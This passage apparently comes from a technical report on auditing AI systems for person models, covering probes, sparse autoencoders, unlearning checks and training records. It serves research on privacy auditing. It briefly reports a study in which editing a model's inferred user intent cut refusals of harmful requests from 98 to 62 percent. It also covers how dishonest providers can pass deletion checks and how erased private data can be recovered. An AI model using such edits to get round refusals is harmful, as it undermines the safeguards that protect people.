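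An auditor could ask a decoder an open question, such as how a resident named Pell tends to respond to job offers. But if the decoder is itself a language model, it may have its own information about Pell. To check, she could ask the same question about internal states recorded while the system processed text about someone else. If the decoder still describes Pell's habits, the answer isn't coming from the system.

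Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the model's own answers instead of labels in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They still needed a fixed list of 13 attributes, including gender, income, political orientation and whether the user's intentions seem harmless. For about 58,000 conversations, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability it gave each option. They call these probabilities the model's beliefs. The aim was to find out what the model had inferred about the user, whether or not it was correct.

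The team then used two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, processes the conversation, while the other, the student, receives only a question about the user. A matrix A compresses the teacher's internal state to 128 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size, and a matrix B adds them to the student's state:

v = A h(teacher), new h(student) = h(student) + B v.

Training adjusts A and B until the student's answers match the beliefs recorded from the full conversation. The student has no other access to the conversation, so any information about the user in the student's answers must come from v.

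Classifiers could read the 13 attributes from v almost as well as from the full internal state. Editing v also changed what the model inferred. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit to v aimed at one attribute changed 78 percent of the answers about that attribute. A similar edit to the full state changed 21 percent, and a random change of the same size changed 13 percent. The edits to v also changed 37 percent of the answers about other attributes, so they were imprecise.

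The paper supports Garg's warning about artificial conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained ordinary probes on prompts with added explicit cues about the user. These probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Classifiers trained on v from natural conversations scored about 0.67 there. An auditor who checks her probe only on test files she wrote herself could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works on real residents.

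Most of what this method extracts describes a default user rather than the individual. The vectors for different users were very similar, and their average described a user who was male, European, middle-income and apolitical. The differences between users concerned attributes that many people share. If an auditor found such a vector for Pell, it would show that the system had put her into several groups, which is only enough for a population baseline. Holmov and colleagues also note that v may not capture everything the model infers about a user, because it depends on the questions they chose.

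A third approach starts from an answer and traces it back through the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this with individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a network. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a fact about a user, such as a love of lifting heavy weights, and asked for an imaginary Wikipedia biography box that included the user's gender. When the model wrote "Male", they calculated how much each neuron had contributed to that answer. They then scored each neuron by

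AUROC = Pr[contribution in a random "male" case > contribution in a random other case],

where 0.5 means that the neuron does not distinguish the cases and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. One neuron scored 1.000 for "male", and another scored 0.902 for "female".

Arora and colleagues call their data set "relatively contrived", and they needed to know the genders to pick out these neurons. They also found that the model does not store its inferences about a user at any fixed position in the text, so an auditor who saves only the internal state at the last word of Pell's letter might miss an inference the model made three sentences earlier.

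### How a model recalls facts about a person

Research on how models recall facts about famous people suggests that there may be no particular part of the network where an auditor could find the information about Pell. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews this research and explains how the recall works.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps an internal state for each. Every layer adds to these states. Suppose the text is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At first, the state for "Jordan" could refer to a country, a river or any number of people. In the early layers, components called attention heads copy information from "Michael" into it. Other components, called MLP layers, combine the two names and add facts associated with the full name, such as that this person is a basketball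 player. In later layers, attention heads at the end of the text copy the sport from the state for "Jordan", and the model writes "basketball".

The weights of an MLP layer connect one pattern of activity to others. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with the Golden Gate Bridge. Its pattern might produce the output

0.9 × "San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss",

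where each phrase stands for a direction in the space of internal states. The same weights store many other facts too. Experiments by Geva and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues in 2023, which intervened on parts of the network, confirmed that MLP layers do most of this work, although attention heads also recall some facts.

If a model stores facts about Pell in this way, they are spread over weights that it also uses for other people and topics. They affect its internal states only when something in the text triggers them. An auditor could examine the states from a million housing decisions and find no trace of Pell because none of the texts mentioned her.

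### Superposition and missing features

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property or thing that a network represents, such as furriness or the Golden Gate Bridge. A model seems to have many more features than neurons. The leading explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons by using overlapping directions.

For example, two neurons can hold three features if the directions are

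A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

When only A is active, the neurons have the values 1 and 0. Reading these values along A gives 1, while reading along B or C gives −0.5. If the network ignores negative readings, as many networks do, it correctly finds only A. When A and B are active together, both readings fall to about 0.5 because the features interfere with each other. This arrangement works well when features rarely occur together. Few texts mention two particular nurses from different towns, so a model could represent both with overlapping directions and little interference.

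In this example, the second neuron is active for both B and C, so its activity alone does not identify either. In a large network, one neuron may take part in dozens or hundreds of features, and the number of directions that barely overlap grows exponentially with the number of neurons. An auditor therefore can't expect to check the neurons one by one and find one that represents only Pell.

Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for separating such features. Each is a second network that rewrites an internal state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original state from that list. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to identify millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Beckmann and Queloz, some of them corresponded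 to famous individuals. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and it was strongest only when the bridge was present.

A network can therefore have a feature for one particular thing or person, but a sparse autoencoder may not find every such feature. It has a limited number of entries, and training optimizes it to reconstruct internal states accurately on average. If Pell comes up in one of every billion tokens, removing all the error on those tokens would improve the average only a billionth as much as removing it on every token. Training will therefore tend to use the entries for more common things, even if the model has plenty of information about her.

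Later research has found other weaknesses. Arora and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the internal states imperfectly and leave an error that nobody can interpret. That error could contain information about Pell. One feature may also split into several entries, and a specific entry may absorb part of a general one. For instance, an entry for "nurse" might stay at zero in texts about Pell because an entry for her hospital had taken over its role. Classifiers trained on labeled examples often outperform sparse autoencoders on the same task. Beckmann and Queloz add that some features reflect statistical accidents or fail to generalize, though researchers are already proposing solutions.

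Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on individual neurons too soon. In their tests, about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs, so features may not be as thoroughly mixed as the theory of superposition suggests. But researchers often rely on descriptions that another language model writes after examining the texts that activate a neuron, and these descriptions can miss what the neuron does. In a test with addition problems, one neuron scored 0.999 for identifying sums that end in 1, but its description was about the word "and" before lists. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "nurse" or "job offers" could easily overlook a neuron that matters for predicting Pell.

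### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

If the auditor finds information about Pell, the housing system may still have read her letters only to get her new address. Its internal states would then probably also contain traces of the three withdrawn acceptances, and a probe could read those traces even if they had no effect on what the system did. Garg stresses that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can decode.

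To test for use, researchers change the internal state and look for a change in the output. One way is to remove the direction that a probe reads. If w has length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (w·h) w,

and a reading along w now gives zero. Another way is to replace part of the state with the corresponding part from a different text, such as another resident's letters. A researcher can also amplify or suppress a group of neurons by multiplying their values by a chosen number.

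Arora and colleagues used the last method on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering "Austin" normally requires working out that the state is Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The team traced the answer to 257 neurons and selected 23 of them by hand, including a small group that seemed to represent Texas. When they suppressed this group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. The model had therefore computed an intermediate result that it never stated and used it to produce the answer. A forecast about a particular person could affect a housing offer in the same way, and this kind of experiment could expose it.

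Holmov and colleagues ran a similar experiment on how Llama-3.1-8B responds to harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but edited the model's internal state so that the user's inferred intent became harmless instead of hostile. Refusals fell from 98 to 62 percent. Random edits of the same size had a much weaker effect, and editing the user's inferred gender had about the same effect as a random edit. Controls like these are essential because almost any large change to a network's internal state will change some of its outputs. In another model, random edits alone changed 27 percent of its answers about its users.

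A successful intervention can exaggerate how much a model uses some information. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge. This showed that the feature can affect what the model writes, but not that it does so in a conversation about tax returns. An auditor gets more realistic evidence by replacing the internal values for Pell with those for another resident, because this keeps the model's state within its normal range.

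If an intervention has no effect, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere in the network. Removing one direction also leaves intact any information that the network encodes in a more complicated form. Changing the letters themselves, as in a black-box experiment, avoids this problem because it affects every route from the letters to the output. But working inside the model lets the auditor find out which information about Pell made the difference, and so distinguish the use of a forecast from the use of an address.

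A probe might also detect a forecast that the system made and then discarded, which no experiment on outputs could do. The auditor would then have to show that the forecast came from the system and not from the probe, since a powerful enough probe can compute one from the facts in the letters.

### When a search finds nothing

Finding nothing is good evidence that a system has no model of a person only if the search would probably have found one. An auditor can estimate how likely that is by planting such models. She could fine-tune copies of the system on facts about invented residents and have a colleague search those copies and some untouched ones without knowing which are which. Suppose the method finds 90 percent of the planted models and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the untouched copies. If the auditor had put the chance that the system has a model of Pell at 50 percent, finding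 nothing should lower her estimate to about 10 percent. If the method finds only 20 percent of the planted models, with the same false alarm rate, her estimate should fall only to 46 percent.

Planted models may be easier to find than real ones, as Cywiński and colleagues warned about the secrets they had planted. The training data also need to mention the invented residents about as often and as directly as they mention Pell, and the auditor may not know how often or how directly they mention him.

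Another possibility is to explain the output completely instead of searching for Pell. Researchers call the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior a circuit. To test whether they have found all of it, they replace everything outside the circuit with average values and measure how much of the behavior remains:

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)).

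Here m is a measure of the behavior, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and "nothing" means that every part has its average value. They also run the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test, and the rest of the network scores 0 on the second. If an auditor could explain a housing decision this well using only parts that carry no information about Pell, she would have good evidence that the system had not used any such information.

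Nobody has come close to this for a decision as complicated as where to house someone. The 200-neuron circuit covered only the choice between "is" and "are", and Arora and colleagues still consider a reasonably complete circuit too large for a person to interpret easily. A small unexplained remainder can also matter. Suppose the housing system prefers a flat in Pell's own town to one elsewhere by 4.0 points, and the circuit accounts for 3.8 of them. The faithfulness is 95 percent, and the remaining 0.2 points could not have reversed this decision. But if another resident's two options were 0.1 points apart, an unexplained 0.2 points could have decided between them.

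A low probe score is particularly easy to misread as evidence that a model lacks information. Garg trained small networks to combine results from several scientific studies, which required estimating a hidden quantity. When the data became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, as if the networks had lost information. But the best R² achievable from the data had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47. The networks had recovered 78 percent of the available gap before the change and 82 percent after it. Similarly, if residents' letters allow only slightly better forecasts than the population baseline, a probe for those forecasts will barely beat the baseline even if the system extracts everything the letters reveal.

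Casper and colleagues suggested that an auditor who tries and fails to train a classifier for a user's politics has stronger evidence than outputs alone could provide. This is reasonable for politics, because the auditor can find thousands of users with known views and confirm that the same method works on other attributes. It is less convincing for a fact about one person, because she may be unable to name the fact in advance, and it may appear only in response to a text she never tries.

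A search that finds nothing is better evidence that the system did not use a model of Pell in a single decision than that it stores no model of her. To show that the weights contain nothing about Pell, the auditor would have to consider every text that might trigger a memory of her, but a single decision produces a limited set of internal states, and the auditor can examine all of them. If nobody saved the states from a decision made last March, though, the auditor would have to run the same version of the system again on exactly the same input.

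## Experiments on checking that a person has been deleted from a model

In a deletion experiment, researchers train a model on facts about certain people, remove those people from the model, and then check for facts that remain. Because they chose the facts, they can count how many the check misses.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model that could equally well have come from training without the deleted records. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of the field, write this condition as

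w′ ~ A(D without F),

where A is the training procedure, D the whole data set, F the records to forget and w′ the new weights. Training involves some randomness, so the condition is that w′ has the same probability distribution as the weights that A would produce from the remaining data.

A provider can delete a person exactly by retraining the model from scratch without the person's data, but for a large model this takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Another exact method that takes less computation is to divide the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. If all of Pell's letters are in one part, the provider has to retrain only one of the 20 models.

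Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and changes its weights until it resembles a retrained one. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the records to forget:

new w = w + η × (average gradient on F).

Changing the minus sign in the usual training update to a plus makes the model worse at predicting those records with each step. It also tends to damage everything else, so most methods add ordinary training on records that the model should keep. Other methods train the model to prefer a different answer, such as "I don't know", or disturb the internal states that the deleted records produce.

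### Invented authors

Most of this research uses a test set called TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language models. Maini, Feng and colleagues built it in *TOFU* (2024) by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. One example, given in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

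Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They also test it on the authors it should remember, on real authors and on general knowledge, to see what else the unlearning damaged.

Invented people give a clean comparison because the fine-tuning data are the only source of facts about them. Nobody knows every document that mentions a real person, so it is impossible to be sure that a model was trained on none of them. With TOFU, researchers can fine-tune the same base model on only the other authors and get a model that never learned about Al-Kuwaiti. In a trial version with 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "tides" and "shadows". A model might have guessed such details from habits it shared with GPT-4, so Maini and colleagues chose each author's birthplace, birth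 year, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

The main measure is the truth ratio,

truth ratio = average P(wrong answer) / P(right answer, reworded),

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. Suppose a model trained on Al-Kuwaiti gives the reworded right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average. The ratio is about 0.17. A model that never learned about him might give 0.2 to both, for a ratio of 1. Rewording matters because a model may lose the exact sentence it trained on and still hold the fact.

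Unlearning succeeds if a statistical test can't distinguish the model's truth ratios from those of the comparison model. It can therefore fail by making the right answer too improbable. If the model gives Al-Kuwaiti's correct birthplace a probability of 0.01 and the wrong answers 0.2, the ratio is 20, which is higher than any model that had never been trained on him would produce. Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods, and none was effective.

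The fictitious authors in *TOFU* resemble private people who appear in one or two documents. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 200 real celebrities and supplies neither the documents to forget nor the documents to keep. This is closer to a provider's situation, but it rules out the clean comparison model. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues) includes both invented biographies with sensitive details and real public ones.

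### Checks on behavior and checks on weights

Xue and colleagues sort the checks by the evidence they use. Behavioral checks use the model's responses. In some, the owner of the data plants a mark before training and later tests whether deletion has removed it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Really Unlearned?*, alter a few training images so that the model misclassifies a different image. If the provider really deletes the altered images, the model should change its answer on that image. Checks like this can't help Pell if she planted nothing in her letters. Other behavioral checks involve running membership inference on the deleted records, trying to reconstruct them, or measuring how quickly the model relearns them. A model that relearns a fact in one round of training probably still had most of it.

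Parametric checks examine the weights or how the provider produced them. One kind relies on a proof, similar to those used in differential privacy, that unlearning is almost equally likely to produce any given model as retraining without the deleted records. Another kind repeats the logged training steps to confirm that none of them used the deleted records, but a provider could forge the log.

Behavioral checks need little computation and often only black-box access, but Xue and colleagues rate all of them as unreliable in accuracy and lacking guarantees. They rate parametric checks as accurate and well founded, but these need the weights or training logs and a great deal of computation, and many of the proofs assume a simpler kind of model than a large neural network. Their survey also cites work by Jeon and colleagues in which a model passed one check and failed another. Checks can go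 wrong even when the provider is honest, and *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest provider can pass existing checks while keeping the information.

### Trying the check on a true deletion

A membership test should score at chance on a record that the model never trained on. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tried the test on models built to meet this condition. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 texts, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same base models on only 800 of those texts. The test compared the 200 omitted texts with texts that neither run had used. Gulati and Wunder counted an AUROC from 0.45 to 0.55 as chance.

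The two models scored 0.474 and 0.473 with abstracts of scientific papers, and 0.122 and 0.257 with passages from books. A score near 0 separates the sets as well as a score near 1 does, so at 0.122 the test ordered about 88 percent of pairs the same way. The test would have reported a failed deletion, although the fine-tuning had never included the passages.

The likely reason is that the comparison passages came from different books. When Gulati and Wunder drew them from the same pool as the omitted ones, the score for Qwen moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change only for Qwen and after seeing the first results, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. An auditor could make the same mistake by comparing Pell's deleted letters with letters from bus drivers in another town. A model trained on other nurses' letters would predict Pell's better than the drivers', and the auditor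 would wrongly conclude that the provider had kept hers.

A membership score at chance can also mislead, because a model too damaged to predict any text can score at chance too. Gulati and Wunder added two requirements. The model's error on the deleted texts had to rise at least half as much as it does under exact retraining, while its error on the kept texts moved by no more than a fifth of that amount. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 10 percent. On the scientific abstracts, exact retraining met all the requirements in each of three runs, but none of the settings they tried for three approximate methods did. In four settings of one method, which alternates gradient ascent with ordinary training, the membership score was at chance on average, but perplexity on the kept texts was between 13 and 49 million times its former level.

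The cutoffs are engineering choices, and larger models may behave differently. But the procedure is practical, because an auditor needs a few retrained models to validate the test, but not new ones for every deletion request.

Gulati and Wunder also examined how often a check errs when it has to pick out the deleted records from a large collection. An auditor might do this to confirm that a provider removed the records it listed and no others. The two best detectors compare the model before and after deletion, and their AUROCs were between 0.994 and 0.9999. However, most records in a real collection are not deleted ones. If π is the share of deleted records, t the share of them that the detector flags and f the share of other records that it flags by mistake, then

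precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When t = 0.95, f = 0.01 and there is one deleted record for every 100 others, precision is 49 percent, so about half of the flagged records are false alarms. Gulati and Wunder projected a precision of 37 to 79 percent for the two detectors at this ratio.

### Evidence that the provider computes

A provider that has deleted Pell's letters may want to show her some evidence. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, call the ability to do so auditability. For each question x and answer y, the provider compares the original model with the unlearned one:

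G(x, y) = average over the words of y of [log P(word, original) − log P(word, unlearned)].

G is 3 if the average log probability of a deleted answer falls from −0.2 to −3.2, and 0.1 if that of a kept answer falls from −0.2 to −0.3. The auditability score is the AUROC of G for separating deleted answers from kept ones, and Tiwary and colleagues treat a method as auditable if it scores 0.95 or above.

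They tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They scored each method on auditability, whether the model forgot what it should, whether it kept its other knowledge, and whether an outsider could tell from its answers that someone had asked for a deletion. The last measure matters because a conspicuous gap where a person used to be itself discloses information. In their summary comparison for removing 20 authors, no method did well on all four measures. Eight were auditable, seven made the model fully forget the authors, four fully hid the deletion, and only one preserved the model's other knowledge well enough. The three methods that were not auditable were also the least effective at making the model forget.

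A high auditability score shows that deletion changed the model's answers about the right people, but not that the information is gone. Pell would also have to trust the provider's calculation, since the provider holds both models. The remedy that Tiwary and colleagues propose makes the score even weaker evidence that the information is gone. It trains the model to widen G directly and then filters the system's answers, which raises auditability and concealment to the level of a retrained model. But the finished system still drafts those answers with the original model, so the weights that learned about the deleted people remain in use. A provider could not truthfully make the no-stored-model claim about such a system, however good its scores.

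### Recovering data that a method has erased

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B until the models reproduced every item exactly. They then applied five unlearning methods to a few of these people and tried to recover the erased data with white-box access to the models.

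Three of the methods use gradient ascent, alone or with training that protects other knowledge. They push the right answer down the model's ranking, often to last place, and an auditor who knows this can look for the answer at the bottom. Suppose the next character of a postcode must be a digit, and the unlearned model ranks 7 as the least likely of the ten. If the model had never learned the postcode, there would be no particular reason for 7 to rank last. Hu and colleagues picked the least likely permitted character at each position. This recovered nearly 97 percent of the erased postcode data from one of the unlearned models, which had produced only nonsense when they asked it for postcodes.

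Another method had trained the model to decline to answer. Asked for an erased year of birth, the model usually gave no useful answer, and its error was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is a perfect answer. When the team restricted it to digits that could form a plausible year and took the most likely ones, the error fell to 0.03, so the model still contained the year. The fifth method, negative preference optimization, limits how far training can lower the probability of an answer. It resisted these simple techniques better, but a wider search still came closer to the erased postcodes and insurance numbers than random guessing did.

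As a control, Hu and colleagues ran the upside-down procedure on a model fine-tuned without the erased facts. The results stayed near chance, so the procedure does not produce data that a model lacks. The postcode test covered only five people, with four wordings of the question for each, so the 97 percent figure is less precise than it sounds, but it is enough to show that the method failed. One of the methods in question, gradient ascent with ordinary training on the kept data, was among those that passed the auditability and forgetting tests of Tiwary and colleagues.

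Hu and colleagues call their own techniques far from optimal, so a better one might recover more.

### Residual knowledge

An auditor can also measure what remains without trying to extract any particular fact. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the internal states of the original model, B, with those of the unlearned model, U. They ask how much each reveals about Y, which is 1 if a text belongs to the data to be forgotten and 0 if it doesn't. Unlearned knowledge is the information about Y that only B contains. Residual knowledge is the information about Y that B and U share. Together they make up everything that the original model's states reveal:

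I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

To estimate the residual part, the team trains two probes to predict Y, one on each model's states, and penalizes them for disagreeing. Whatever the probes can predict while agreeing is information that survived. The table gives the team's results for the 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU, with the sum of the two quantities added.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
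| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent with training on kept data | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| A simplified version of it | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Disturbing the internal states | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Exact retraining | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

The last two approximate methods score almost the same on forget quality, the usual measure of how closely a model's answers resemble those of a retrained model, but one leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge as the other. Retraining leaves almost none, as expected.

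All five methods started from the same original model, so the sum, I(Y; B), should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. With estimation error that large, the difference between 0.41 and 0.08 is believable, but the difference between 0.14 and 0.08 is doubtful. The estimate of residual knowledge is also a lower bound, so a low value may mean only that the probes were too weak.

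This audit measures residual knowledge instead of giving a verdict, so it has no error rate like those of the other checks. Goel and colleagues instead tested whether residual knowledge predicts the success of attacks that try to undo unlearning. Across three families of models, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a strong membership test.

In this study, residual knowledge covers only membership. If a model retains 0.41 bits, its internal states help an auditor tell whether a question is about one of the deleted authors, but not where that author was born. An auditor looking for a model of a person needs to check for particular sensitive attributes, which Goel and colleagues leave to future work.

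### From outputs to intermediate states

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) developed a check that uses an image classifier's internal states to judge whether images have been deleted from it. The check runs the original and the unlearned model on the deleted images and measures how far the internal states have changed in four respects: which units are active, the direction of the state, which other images have similar states, and how closely the state fits with others of its kind. It then subtracts the changes for comparable images that the model should have kept, because any update to a model changes its states somewhat. It accepts the deletion if a permutation test shows that at least two of the four measures exceed what chance would produce.

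Zhou and colleagues measured how often the check gave the right verdict. It accepted 98.9 percent of genuine deletions of a whole class of images and 94.9 percent of those of scattered images. In one of the data sets, which consists of photographs of faces, each class is one person, so deleting a class there means deleting a person. The check also rejected more than 99 percent of submissions that imitated the outputs of an unlearned model but had deleted nothing.

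The check made more mistakes with updates that changed the model in other ways. When the provider deleted the wrong images, the check accepted 2.4 percent of the class deletions and 6.3 percent of the scattered ones. When the provider trained the model further on the images it was supposed to delete, the figures were 3.2 and 7.1 percent. The check did much worse with unfinished deletions, accepting the result 84 percent of the time when three quarters of a class had been removed. If it behaved the same way on language models, a provider that removed 30 of Pell's 40 letters and overlooked the rest would usually pass.

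Nobody has yet shown that the check works on language models, and Zhou and colleagues leave that to later research. The check also depends on the auditor getting accurate readings of the internal states from the model the provider actually uses.

The four studies of language models were all limited to removing facts that fine-tuning had recently added to models with 1 to 9 billion weights. A newspaper column that Pell wrote years ago would have entered a much larger model during its original training, mixed in with the rest of the training data, and no retrained copy would exist for comparison.

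### What remains after a perfect deletion

Suppose a provider deletes Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti perfectly, by retraining the model without his 20 questions and answers. The new model can still answer "Kuwait" when asked where he was born, because his surname means "the Kuwaiti". TOFU's names often allow guesses like this, since GPT-4 generated each one to fit the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth. Such guesses don't count against the provider when the truth ratio is used, because the comparison model can make them too.

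The model can also predict what Al-Kuwaiti would do from facts about similar people. If a publisher asks whether he would agree to write a sequel, and 70 percent of comparable novelists in the remaining data agreed when asked, the model gives him a 70 percent chance. This is only the population baseline, but it is still a forecast about a man the provider has promised to delete from the model.

Then the publisher pastes in a page from Al-Kuwaiti's diary, in which he writes that he never goes back to a finished story. The model lowers the chance that he will accept to 10 percent. If he declines, the new forecast beats the baseline by log₂(0.9/0.3), or about 1.6 bits. The system now has a person model of Al-Kuwaiti in its context, although its weights contain none of his records.

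Deletion benchmarks deliberately leave out this kind of prediction. Hu and colleagues chose items like insurance numbers partly because nobody can work out one person's number from another's. TOFU's fictional authors appear only in their own profiles, so deleting a profile deletes everything about that author. But Pell's colleagues have written about her, and their letters stay in the training data when hers are removed. Suppose the original model predicts 80 percent of her choices correctly, a model retrained without her letters predicts 70 percent, and group facts alone give 60 percent. A deletion test compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, so an unlearned model that predicts 70 percent passes. An auditor looking for a model of Pell would compare that 70 percent with the 60 percent from group facts and find that a model of her remains.

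Deletion tests therefore check what matters to someone who wants to withdraw her records, and perhaps to a regulator who has ordered a provider to delete them, but they test only part of the no-stored-model claim. Researchers could test more of that claim by also comparing the unlearned model's forecasts about the person with the population baseline, with and without some of her writing in context.

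## Records of training and use, and designs that keep personal data out

A provider that never trained on Ruth Pell's letters still has to convince an auditor of that. It can keep records of what went into the system, or build the system so that her letters never reach the part that makes decisions about her. Such evidence can show what the system received, but not what it has inferred about her from other material.

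### Commitments

A list of training documents is weak evidence if the provider can rewrite it after a complaint. A cryptographic commitment prevents that. The provider runs its data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint. Finding a second file with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible, so the provider can't change the data afterwards without detection. It can later reveal all or part of the data for others to check against the fingerprint.

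*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions a common construction, the Merkle tree. The provider hashes every record into a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint remains. With 1,048,576 records, this takes 20 rounds, and the provider can prove that a record is in the tree by revealing 20 other fingerprints. If the provider has sorted the records by fingerprint, it can also prove that a record is absent by revealing the two neighboring fingerprints that the missing one would fall between.

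Such a proof covers only an exact file. If someone adds one space to Pell's letter, its fingerprint changes and the search finds nothing. The commitment also doesn't prove that the model was trained on that data, since a provider could publish the fingerprint of one collection and train on another.

### Records made during training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made an early attempt to establish that connection, which they called Proof-of-Training-Data. The provider gives the auditor its data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor repeats only a few segments and checks the others with tests that need less. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, so each checkpoint should better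 predict the data that the provider says was used just before it was saved. In experiments with GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, the new tests took about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training.

The protocol also makes forging much harder. The provider must derive the random seed for the run from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r),

where H is the hash function, the d's are the records and r is a number the provider picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the records. A forger who replaces Pell's letter with another record gets a new seed and therefore a different order for the entire data set, so he can no longer pick a convenient substitute batch at each step.

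But Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses so little computation will almost certainly miss a change to a few records. If the provider added 40 undeclared letters to one segment, the auditor would not know which texts to test, and would notice only if she happened to repeat that segment.

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every update during training. Each entry contains fingerprints of the batch, the weights before and after the update, and the previous entry, along with a signature made with a key that expires after one use. Nobody can therefore alter or remove an earlier entry without breaking the chain. Once an entry is fixed, a random draw determines whether the system repeats that update and compares the results. Hashing all the weights every time would be slow, so the system multiplies them by a small set of fixed vectors and hashes the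 products. For a model with two billion weights, the largest in the study, this slowed training by at most 19 percent.

An auditor can then check whether the training run used a particular text, such as Pell's letter. The record holds a fingerprint for every sequence of, say, 32 consecutive tokens in the training data. She computes the same fingerprints for the letter and looks for matches, which also finds the letter when it is quoted in a longer document. Earlier statistical methods could usually give evidence only that a text was used, whereas a complete record can also give evidence that it was not.

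How far she can trust that answer depends on the chance of catching undeclared data. In the experiments, the system repeated 1 percent of the updates. If a provider cheats in k updates, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^k,

which is 95 percent for 300 updates but only 33 percent for 40, and 1 percent for a single one. Liu and Sharma wanted to detect the amounts of hidden data that could corrupt a model's behavior, and for that the rate is high enough. Pell's 40 letters are a smaller target. Repeating 10 percent of the updates would raise the chance of catching 40 bad ones to about 99 percent, at a higher cost.

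The recording program also runs on the provider's machines. The fast version assumes that the provider can't forge or take apart the deliberately obscured program that signs the entries, which is an engineering assumption, not a proven result. The auditor also needs the starting weights, and if they came from another developer's model, the record doesn't show what that model had learned. A provider that changed one token in every 32 would leave no matching run.

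### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Rerunning a sample of training updates leaves the rest unchecked. A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step and keeps the data and weights secret. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the proof does not hide the training procedure, which many companies regard as a trade secret.

The provider first rewrites the training as a large set of equations in whole numbers. It commits to the data, the weights and the intermediate results, and then answers random challenges about them. Neural networks mostly add up products, and a method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, or 30 rounds for about a billion terms. The auditor sends a random number in each round, and a provider with the wrong sum is very unlikely to keep its answers consistent through the last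 round.

If c and w are the published commitments, a valid proof establishes that the provider knows data D, weights W and random choices r for which

commit(D) = c, commit(W) = w and W = A(D, r),

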